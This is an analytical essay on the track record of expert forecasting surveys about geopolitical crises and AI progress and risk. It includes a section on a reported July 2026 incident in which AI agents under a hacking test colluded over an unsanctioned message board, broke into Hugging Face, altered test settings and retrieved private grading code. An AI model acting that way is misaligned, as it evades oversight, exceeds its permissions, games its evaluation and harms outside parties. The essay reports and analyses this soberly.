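In February 2014, TRIP asked more than 2,000 scholars whether Russian military forces would intervene in response to the crisis in Ukraine. Of the 908 who answered, under 14% said yes, 57% said no, and the rest weren't sure. The New Republic included the result in a series on the year's worst predictions. The poll ran from the evening of 24 February to the end of 27 February, according to Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention*, so it was still open when unmarked Russian soldiers seized Crimea's parliament on the morning of the 27th.

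Good Authority also compared groups of respondents and found that specialists in security or in Russia and eastern Europe did somewhat better than others. Scholars at the 25 most prestigious institutions and those who identified with the liberal school, which emphasises international law and institutions, did worst. However, liberals and constructivists who studied law and institutions were right about twice as often as those who didn't (15% against 7%).

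These differences all come from a single event. As Good Authority points out, conspiracy theorists who see military intervention behind every crisis would have looked like good forecasters. The poll is good evidence that most scholars were wrong about Crimea, but we can't infer much from it about which scholars to trust next time.

TRIP asked a similar question before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (*TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, 2022) contacted 4,798 scholars between 16 December 2021 and 31 January 2022, and 760 responded. They randomly assigned about half to a question about Russia and Ukraine, and the rest to one about China and Taiwan.

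| Will it use military force in the next year? | Yes | No | Don't know | Average confidence, 0–10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia, against Ukraine (378 answers) | 55.8% | 20.1% | 24.1% | 6.3 |
| China, against Taiwan (341 answers) | 10.6% | 68.6% | 20.8% | 6.9 |

Among scholars who gave a definite answer on Ukraine, 74% correctly expected Russia to use force, up from about 20% in 2014. Most of those who gave a definite answer on Taiwan were also right not to predict war, so they weren't just predicting war everywhere.

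The improvement is real, but better information probably explains much of it. By mid-December 2021 the American government had been warning publicly about an invasion for weeks. The question was also too broad. Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* points out that the researchers didn't ask about a full-scale invasion, so "yes" could have referred to some limited action. The Preventive Priorities Survey has the same problem. Specifying a number of troops or a distance from the border would have fixed the question.

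Like the Forum's vote shares, a share of scholars isn't a probability. The confidence ratings don't solve this, because a 7 out of 10, like the Forum's 3.5 out of 5, has no fixed meaning. Because the question was clear, we can tell who was right, but not how well anyone judged the odds.

### Putting the Forum's risks to scientists

The scientists' survey differs from the Forum's mainly in its respondents. Future Earth and its partners, including the International Science Council, used the 35 risks and the 1-to-5 scales from the Forum's 2021 edition and received 219 complete responses in June and July 2021. Respondents needed at least a master's degree, and their expertise was mainly in environmental risks.

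The scientists rated 33 of the 35 risks as both more likely and higher in impact than the Forum's respondents did. The exceptions were prolonged economic stagnation and debt crises in large economies. The gap was especially wide for natural resource crises and geophysical disasters such as earthquakes. The two groups still ranked the risks in a fairly similar order, with environmental risks and infectious disease near the top.

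There is very little evidence so far about which group was more accurate, because the ten-year horizon runs to 2031. An earthquake killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey and Syria in February 2023, which fits the scientists' higher rating for geophysical disasters. But earthquakes or tsunamis on that scale also occurred in 2004, 2005, 2008 and 2010, so both groups should have expected another. No large economy has had a sovereign debt crisis since the survey, which also slightly favours the scientists.

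Counting such cases doesn't show that the scientists were more accurate, because a group that rates nearly everything higher will look better after a disaster, like the "extremist" forecaster described earlier. The similar order of the ratings suggests that the scientists largely agreed with the other group about which risks stand out, but used a higher part of the scale.

The scientists' ratings also seem to have reflected recent events. After COVID-19, they rated infectious disease higher on both measures than in their 2019 survey. They rated economic risks as less likely than before, although American inflation had already passed 5% when they answered and was still rising. Recruiting people with more scientific training didn't remove the recency effect, although few of them were answering about their own field.

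### A firm that marks its own forecasts

Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, publishes ten "top risks" every January. The firm's president, Ian Bremmer, and chairman, Cliff Kupchan, write the list themselves, so it isn't a survey. It is a useful contrast because the firm's media subsidiary reviews the forecasts when the year ends, which the Forum doesn't do systematically.

GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* assesses all ten forecasts, including the failures. It calls the prediction of an unmanaged breakdown between the United States and China the least accurate, since the two governments found ways to contain their dispute. Bremmer and Kupchan also expected the dollar to rise, but it fell, and they expected tariffs to damage the economy more than they did. One of their best forecasts was that a provocation by Iran would bring swift American and Israeli strikes, which was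 borne out by the twelve-day war in June.

The reviewer credits roughly four of the ten forecasts without serious reservations, and calls two of those "easy". Because the forecasts are written as arguments instead of ratings, the reviewer can check the reasoning as well as the outcome. But they don't include probabilities, so scoring them takes a lot of judgement. The AI forecast was that governments would regulate lightly and safeguards would fall behind the technology. The reviewer called this "a bit early", citing chip exports and the Chinese Communist Party's control of its own politics, which hardly address the claim.

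Forecasters who review their own work are also lenient about risks they left off the list. The pandemic wasn't among the firm's top risks for 2020, published that January. In GZERO Media's *Reviewing the Top Risks of 2020*, the reviewer, who discloses having worked on these reports for 16 years, labels a forecast about Iran and its neighbours the "major miss" and argues that COVID-19 mainly worsened risks already on the list. That is partly fair, since the pandemic did feed the dispute over the American election, but a reader who had prepared for all ten risks would still not have been ready for a pandemic. An item-by-item review can't detect omissions, which were also the worst failures of the Preventive Priorities Survey.

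### Tetlock's benchmark

The largest study of this kind of judgement is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s to 2003, he collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as a rise, a fall or little change.

On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and clearly worse than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and roughly a quarter of the events they called certain didn't. They were no more accurate in their own specialty than outside it. Famous experts tended to do worse, much as respondents from the most prestigious universities did poorly in the Crimea poll. Experts who drew on many ideas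 and doubted themselves did better than those who applied one theory to everything.

A survey has an advantage over Tetlock's individual experts, because averaging many people's estimates cancels some of their errors. (The superforecasters in Tetlock's later tournaments did better still.) But averaging doesn't correct errors that respondents share, such as dismissing an invasion because it seems irrational, and it can't help with a conflict missing from the survey's list.

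## What surveys of AI experts have got right and wrong so far

Expert surveys about AI are easier to check than most because AI's rapid progress has already settled questions that many respondents expected to stay open for decades. There is now a decent record of how well experts predicted that progress, but very little evidence of how well they predicted AI's harms, which are the main subject of risk surveys.

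### AI in the Global Risks Perception Survey

"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" has been a separate risk in the World Economic Forum's survey for three editions.

| Edition | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 29th of 34 | 6th |
| 2025 | 31st of 33 | 6th |
| 2026 | 30th of 33 | 5th |

The World Economic Forum found that AI rises further in rank between the two-year and ten-year horizons than any other risk in its Global Risks Report 2026. Respondents seem to regard AI as a serious problem that will mostly arrive after 2028.

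AI's high ten-year rank is probably due largely to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, between the surveys for the 2023 and 2024 editions. The closest entry in the 2023 edition, "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", was outside the top ten on both horizons. In the 2024 edition, AI had its own entry and ranked 6th over ten years. The remaining frontier technologies, such as quantum computing, rank only 25th over ten years in the 2026 edition, so the concern is specifically about AI.

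There was some earlier concern about new technology. The World Economic Forum's comparison of the last five years lists "adverse tech advances" as the 8th long-term risk in the 2022 edition. But that rank comes from a question about when each risk would become a critical threat, so it isn't comparable with AI's later ranks for severity.

Some of this increase was justified, because ChatGPT was real evidence that AI was improving faster than most people had thought. The ten-year rank also hasn't fallen back as ChatGPT became familiar, which suggests that the increase wasn't just a recency effect like the one for infectious disease after COVID-19. If anything, the slight fall in the two-year rank in the 2025 edition is more surprising, because it followed a year in which companies had adopted AI on a large scale. The World Economic Forum itself warned readers against complacency.

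In the 2026 edition, AI ranked 8th among the risks respondents chose as most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, but 30th for severity over two years. Only about 50 people chose AI, and both results could come from a small group of very worried respondents among many who weren't worried.

### What machine-learning researchers expected

AI Impacts surveys have asked people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences for dates and probabilities that can be compared with events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 survey and compares it with those of 2016 and 2022.

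| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance that AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

The response rates are low but normal for a large survey of specialists. In 2023, Grace and colleagues compared a sample of respondents with a sample of people who hadn't answered. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The low response from industry is unfortunate because people at the companies building the largest models probably knew the most about what was coming.

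In 2023, each respondent considered four of 39 tasks and gave three pairs of probabilities and years for when each would become feasible. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

The table compares forecasts for some of the tasks with what happened. The dates from the 2016 survey are median answers, counted from that year. For many tasks in the 2023 survey, the published text gives only an upper limit on the date by which respondents saw an even chance of AI doing the task.

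| Task | Even chance, 2016 survey | Even chance, 2023 survey | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | By 2033 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2021–22 | By 2033 | No robot could do it by 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2023 | By 2033 | Chatbots could do it in 2023 |
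| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | By 2033 | Reached in 2025 |
| Build a website that takes payments, from a specification | Not asked | By 2028 | Coding agents could do it by 2025 |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software | Not asked | By 2033 | Automated systems did it in a US government contest in 2025 |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved mathematics problem | Not asked | 2050 | 2026, depending on how much human help is allowed |

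For a while the 2016 respondents looked well calibrated. By a rough count in February 2023, AI had publicly achieved 10 of that survey's 32 tasks, while the median answers implied about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Shuffling them among the tasks made the score worse (0.31), so respondents had some idea of which tasks would come first. A forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, but nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% of the tasks would be achieved by then.

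That score also depends on treating the history essay as not yet achieved. Counting it as achieved, which seems fair given the chatbots released that winter, raises the score to 0.24, barely better than answering 50% to everything. The median respondent had also expected that by 2020 it would be feasible for AI to beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds. No AI had done so, most likely because no major lab had tried very hard, in which case respondents may have been right that it was feasible.

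Respondents then missed the acceleration in language, code and mathematics. The 2022 survey closed in August, less than four months before ChatGPT came out, but respondents thought AI was about five years from doing several tasks that ChatGPT could do. In the journal version of their paper, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Despite six years of progress, respondents in 2022 gave later dates for 15 of the tasks than respondents in 2016 had. AI achieved many of the tasks soon after the 2022 survey.

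Baobao Zhang and colleagues found something similar in a separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They surveyed 296 researchers and also went back to people who had answered in 2016. The returning respondents moved the year by which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076, so after three years it was 11 years further away. The newly contacted researchers gave 2060 for a similar milestone and expected AI to manage many specific tasks sooner than the 2016 respondents had. The difference between the groups suggests that forecasts depend about as much on who answers as on what has happened between surveys.

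Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, after moving only one year in the previous six. In hindsight, respondents were right to bring their dates forward, and for mathematics they should have moved them much more. A sudden change in forecasts after a vivid event like the release of ChatGPT is therefore not necessarily an overreaction.

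### The unsolved mathematics problem

The largest gap between forecast and outcome is on a question that AI Impacts added in 2023. It asked when AI could take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems (seven problems, each with a US$1 million prize), and "solve one without more input from humans". Respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2050, the most distant forecast for any of the 39 tasks.

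In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that can check every step of the proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

The proof doesn't quite meet the survey's wording, because it had human input that was probably important. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A strict judge would say this proof alone doesn't settle the question.

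A closer case is another Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found a solution in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the agents had a valuable hint.

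The survey also asked whether the milestone was feasible, not whether anyone had reached it. Given both results, it is hard to believe that a leading lab couldn't solve some long-standing problem without help within a year. On that reading, AI reached the milestone in 2026, about 24 years before the date by which the survey gave it a 50% chance.

This was a big error, though a smaller one than "24 years early" suggests. An even chance by 2050 leaves some chance of a much earlier date. If respondents had assumed the same chance each year, they would have given about 7% to the first three years, and events that unlikely do sometimes happen. Their errors in the same direction on several mathematical tasks are stronger evidence against them. They also got the order wrong. Grace and colleagues note that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve such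 a problem, but AI solved one before even the date they had given for the novel.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI researchers aren't trained forecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a direct comparison of how accurately the two groups predicted events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to set up, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and most of the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk generally.

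Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others. The questions ranged from AI test scores a year or two ahead to human extinction by 2100.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, from any cause. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Grace and colleagues list the median estimates for extinction caused by AI as 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, so the experts' estimate was about eight times as high.

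*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters argued for months without materially changing each other's views. Some participants later blamed the format, in which busy people exchanged written comments, often more than a week apart. Selection may also have kept the two groups' views apart. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts were also much more likely to drop out (51% against 19%). Their median is therefore a poor guide to what specialists in general believe.

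By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
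| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. Their median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, while the experts' was 2030.

The experts did better than superforecasters on these four outcomes, giving each two to four times as much probability, but this doesn't establish that they understood AI better. The outcomes share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, and there they were less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure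 was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists expect technology to advance faster than generalists do, and that expectation happened to be more accurate for AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

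The no-change rule did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. It would have done very badly on AI test scores. A forecaster can therefore have a good average across many topics and still be badly wrong about the fastest-moving one.

### Did the accurate forecasters worry more?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with the risks the same person had estimated for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so short-run accuracy gives readers no reason to trust the higher estimates of catastrophe over the lower ones, or the reverse.

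The accuracy score mixes AI with subjects like the price of hydrogen, so it might hide a relationship that exists for AI alone. The experts gave higher estimates of both AI progress and AI risk than superforecasters, and they were less wrong about progress, but the two groups also differ in many other ways.

A deeper problem is that the two camps on AI risk mostly agreed about the near future and disagreed about what happens after AI becomes very capable. The tournament included 45 shorter-run indicators, and participants who were very worried about AI and those who weren't gave surprisingly similar answers. Results can't favour either camp on questions where both expected the same thing.

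The institute had also tested how well participants predicted each other's answers, as a possible early sign of good judgement. Those who predicted best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. That might mean they had better judgement, or just that people with typical views are better at guessing what others think.

More forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

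### A panel that keeps answering

One-off AI surveys quickly become outdated. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the same people answer new questions every month for three years. It began with 339 experts, including computer scientists, employees of AI companies, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. A fixed panel makes it much easier to tell whether results changed because opinions changed or because different people answered, which is a problem for both the Forum's survey and AI Impacts'.

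In the institute's first results, published in November 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI can, for example, outperform any human software engineer and compress years of research into weeks. They generally expected faster progress than the public did. When superforecasters disagreed with the experts, they usually expected slower progress, as they had in 2022.

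The median expert on the panel also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. The Riemann proof easily meets that wording, since assistance counts. A 60% chance over about 15 years is roughly 6% per year if the chance is constant, and the event came after about a year. So even in 2025, after the Olympiad gold, the median expert probably expected a longer wait.

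Most of the panel's early questions don't resolve until 2027, 2030 or 2040, so for now its results show more about what experts think than about how accurate their forecasts are. In time, the panel should be the best source on both.

### Progress has a record, but harm mostly doesn't

Experts who were wrong about AI progress have a reason to reconsider their views on its dangers, because people who thought a dangerous ability was decades away may not have thought hard about what would follow. Those views could still be right, because harm also depends on who uses the ability, how well developers control it, and how governments and companies respond.

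In a study published in 2025, the institute asked 46 biosecurity specialists about the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the specialists thought AI wouldn't do that until after 2030, but tests indicated that it had by April 2025.

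The specialists' forecast of the ability was therefore wrong by at least five years. It is unclear whether their estimate of the harm was right. Even if the risk is exactly 1.5% per year, there is a 93% chance that five years will pass without such an epidemic, so its absence is only weak evidence about the estimate's accuracy.

Estimates of extinction risk are even harder to test, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened, and a few years of survival is weak evidence against a higher estimate. If the tournament's AI experts are right about a 3% chance by 2100, and the risk is spread evenly over time, the chance of extinction before 2030 is about 0.3%. Surviving until then would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate over the experts' by only 1.003 to one.

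AI Impacts' estimates of harm have also been surprisingly stable. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome (the question gives human extinction as an example) was 5% in all three surveys, even though the expected date of human-level AI moved by 13 years. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, while prominent researchers were signing public warnings about extinction. A recency effect would probably have raised it. The stable median could mean that respondents held considered views that a chatbot didn't change, or that 5% is a convenient way to say "unlikely but possible".

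Their nearer-term worries resembled those of the Forum's respondents, who answered at about the same time. In October 2023, 86% of the researchers thought that AI making it easy to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, the highest share for any of the eleven scenarios. The small number of AI fakes in the 2024 elections counts slightly against them, but most of the thirty years are still ahead.

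One forecast about AI safety can be checked in 2028. Grace and colleagues asked whether users that year would be able to know the true reasons for a typical leading AI system's choices, and only 20% of respondents thought this was more likely than not.

### Did the Hugging Face break-in count?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

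This sounds like the kind of event that worried respondents have in mind. Whether it is one depends on which survey is being checked.

| Survey item | What has to happen | Does the break-in count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forum: "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" | AI harms people, businesses, ecosystems or economies | Yes |
| Forum: definition of a global risk | Harm to a significant proportion of world GDP, population or natural resources | No |
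| AI Impacts: some leading AI systems in 2043 | Find unexpected ways to achieve goals | Yes, 17 years early |
| AI Impacts: some leading AI systems in 2043 | Take actions to attain power | Arguable |
| AI Impacts: scenario of concern | A powerful AI with wrongly set goals causes a catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Persuasion tournament: catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | No |

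The Forum's survey is the hardest to score. Respondents to the 2025 edition ranked AI 31st of 33 risks over a period that includes July 2026. That ranking was either complacent or about right, depending on which of the Forum's definitions is used. The Forum's description of the AI risk is so broad that harm to a single company meets it, and AI had certainly harmed companies before 2026. But its general definition of a global risk is so demanding that almost nothing involving AI has met it.

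Someone checking the survey against events could just as well count the break-in as "cyber insecurity", which ranked 6th on the two-year horizon in the 2026 edition. It would then support one of the survey's higher rankings instead of casting doubt on one of its lowest.

The item about attaining power is arguable because it depends on what the agents were trying to do. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of five agents that ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code. Someone worried about AI would call that seizing control of the system that grades them. A sceptic would reply that the agents had been given a hacking task and took it too far. Both descriptions fit the facts, and the survey didn't define "power".

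According to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026), the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In the 2023 survey, 82% of researchers thought it likely or very likely that some AI systems would, by 2043, find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. This supports the state's claim about the general kind of behaviour, but no survey had asked about hundreds of agents cooperating to attack an outside company, or about anything like it as early as 2026.

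How much the break-in should change someone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe depends on what they believed before. A researcher who already expected AI agents to behave this way has learned mainly that it happened sooner than they expected. Someone whose estimate was low because they believed isolated agents would stay isolated has a much better reason to raise that estimate.

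## How to read a survey of expert opinion on AI risk

Nobody can score most forecasts of AI harm yet, so a reader has to judge a survey of them mainly by how the researchers ran it. It helps to check who answered, what the question was, how the researchers combined the answers, and when they collected them, before considering what conclusions the result supports.

### Who answered

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and 38% of those gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction. The share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 6%, if no non-respondents would have given that answer, to 91%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable, but if non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give that answer, the share would be 22%.

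Grace and colleagues took several steps to narrow that range. They paid people US$50 to answer, and their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that researchers worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. They also compared people who answered with people who didn't. Besides the shortage of industry researchers, they found that women were 66% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia 84%. These differences would bias the results only if the missing people would have answered differently. Researchers in industry and academia both gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, so having too few from industry probably didn't change the overall median. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, so more answers from Asia might have raised it slightly.

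Checks like these can't show whether people worried about AI were more likely to respond. But only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so the sample wasn't mostly people already committed to the issue.

Whom a survey asks usually makes a bigger difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey that put a slightly adapted AI Impacts question to the audience at the Harvard event. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed about the danger. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered.

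| Who answered | What they estimated | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI | 5% (median) |
| People working on long-term AI risk, 2021 | Most of the future's value lost because AI systems don't do what people wanted | 30% (median) |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 40–60% (median) |
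| Worried specialists in the institute's group of 22 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics in the same group, mainly superforecasters | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |

The questions differ, but not by enough to explain a range from 0.12% to about 50%. Safety researchers may give high estimates because they have studied the problem, or they may have chosen the field because they were already worried. Both are probably true. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought little about it, and Grace and colleagues point out the same ambiguity. (Their preprint also has a table in which 71% of the first group gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome. That can't be right if the group's median was 5%, as another table has it.)

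*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. This is a reason to discount some of the low estimates, and there is also reason to discount some of the high ones, which come from people whose colleagues nearly all share their worry.

Superforecasters don't always give lower estimates of AI risk than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the ninth round of its expert panel, asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does US$100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%.

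### What the question was

AI Impacts randomly gives people different versions of the same question, which makes its surveys the best evidence on how wording affects answers. In 2023, half the respondents estimated the chance that AI would outperform people at every task by certain dates, and the other half estimated how many years it would take for that chance to reach certain levels. The first group's answers implied an even chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts weighted them equally to get its published date of 2047.

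Asking about occupations instead of tasks had an even larger effect. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every occupation the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. People asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and these examples may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have been estimating when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

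The questions about extinction gave more consistent results, at least for the median.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Extremely bad" outcome (e.g. extinction), as one of five possible results of human-level AI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
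| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row is higher than the second, though it should be lower because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. A gap this large between the two means would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, as it did for the forecasters who considered a Soviet invasion of Poland.

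The format may explain why the first mean is so low. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide 100% among several categories lean towards equal shares. This tendency pulls each answer towards 20% when there are five categories, and towards 50% when the question is yes-or-no.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it surveyed college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament. Those who saw the odds of some rare events and then answered in odds gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. The effect on specialists is probably smaller, because they are more used to probabilities and have often settled on a number beforehand, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter.

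Researchers sometimes misreport the question they asked. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert on its panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the actual question, which was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. That expert should answer 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%. The published figure is therefore compatible with experts thinking rapid progress less than half as likely as reported. The institute has since corrected its report, but some respondents probably misread the question too.

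### Median or mean

Suppose ten experts give these chances of an AI catastrophe: 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 80%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%. The mean is 15.9%, and the two highest answers account for three quarters of it. Responses to the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment had almost the same median and mean.

The median is the middle expert's estimate, and it would stay the same if the most worried expert said 99%. The mean is the probability to use if a decision maker can't tell which of the ten experts is right and each deserves equal trust. For a government facing a possible loss of US$1 trillion, the expected loss is US$159 billion by the mean and US$50 billion by the median. The mean is the better starting point for that decision because the highest estimates might be correct, and the median doesn't reflect how high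 they are.

The mean depends heavily on a few people. If the 80% answer came from someone who misread the question, removing it lowers the mean to 8.8% and leaves the median at 5%. Before budgeting for US$159 billion, the government should find out who gave the two highest answers and why.

A campaigner could also correctly report that 40% of these experts see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a policy paper, uses the real survey's equivalent figure, 38%, as part of its evidence for "a broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. But the other 62% of respondents gave less than 10%, and the question wasn't limited to misaligned AI. The 58% who gave at least 5% would have supported the claim better, though that isn't a broad consensus either.

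### When people answered

Recent news doesn't always explain a rise in concern from one survey to the next. AI Impacts collected its 2023 answers over two weeks in October, after a year that had brought GPT-4 and two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that 48% of respondents to the first survey wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. By 2023 the share was 70%, but most of the increase had happened by 2022, before ChatGPT.

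Different people answered Grace and colleagues' surveys in 2022 and 2023. The first drew on two conferences and the second on six publication venues. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest. Asking the same people again is a more reliable way to measure how opinion changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time its panel answered a question again. The question was about AI's effect on society by 2040, and panellists had first answered it in summer 2025.

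Even a few days' difference in timing can affect a survey's results. In the panel's ninth round, which closed on 10 June 2026, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the American government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because the models were already out, but people answering a week later would surely have had it in mind. The panel also answered before the Hugging Face break-in in July.

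### What the number can bear

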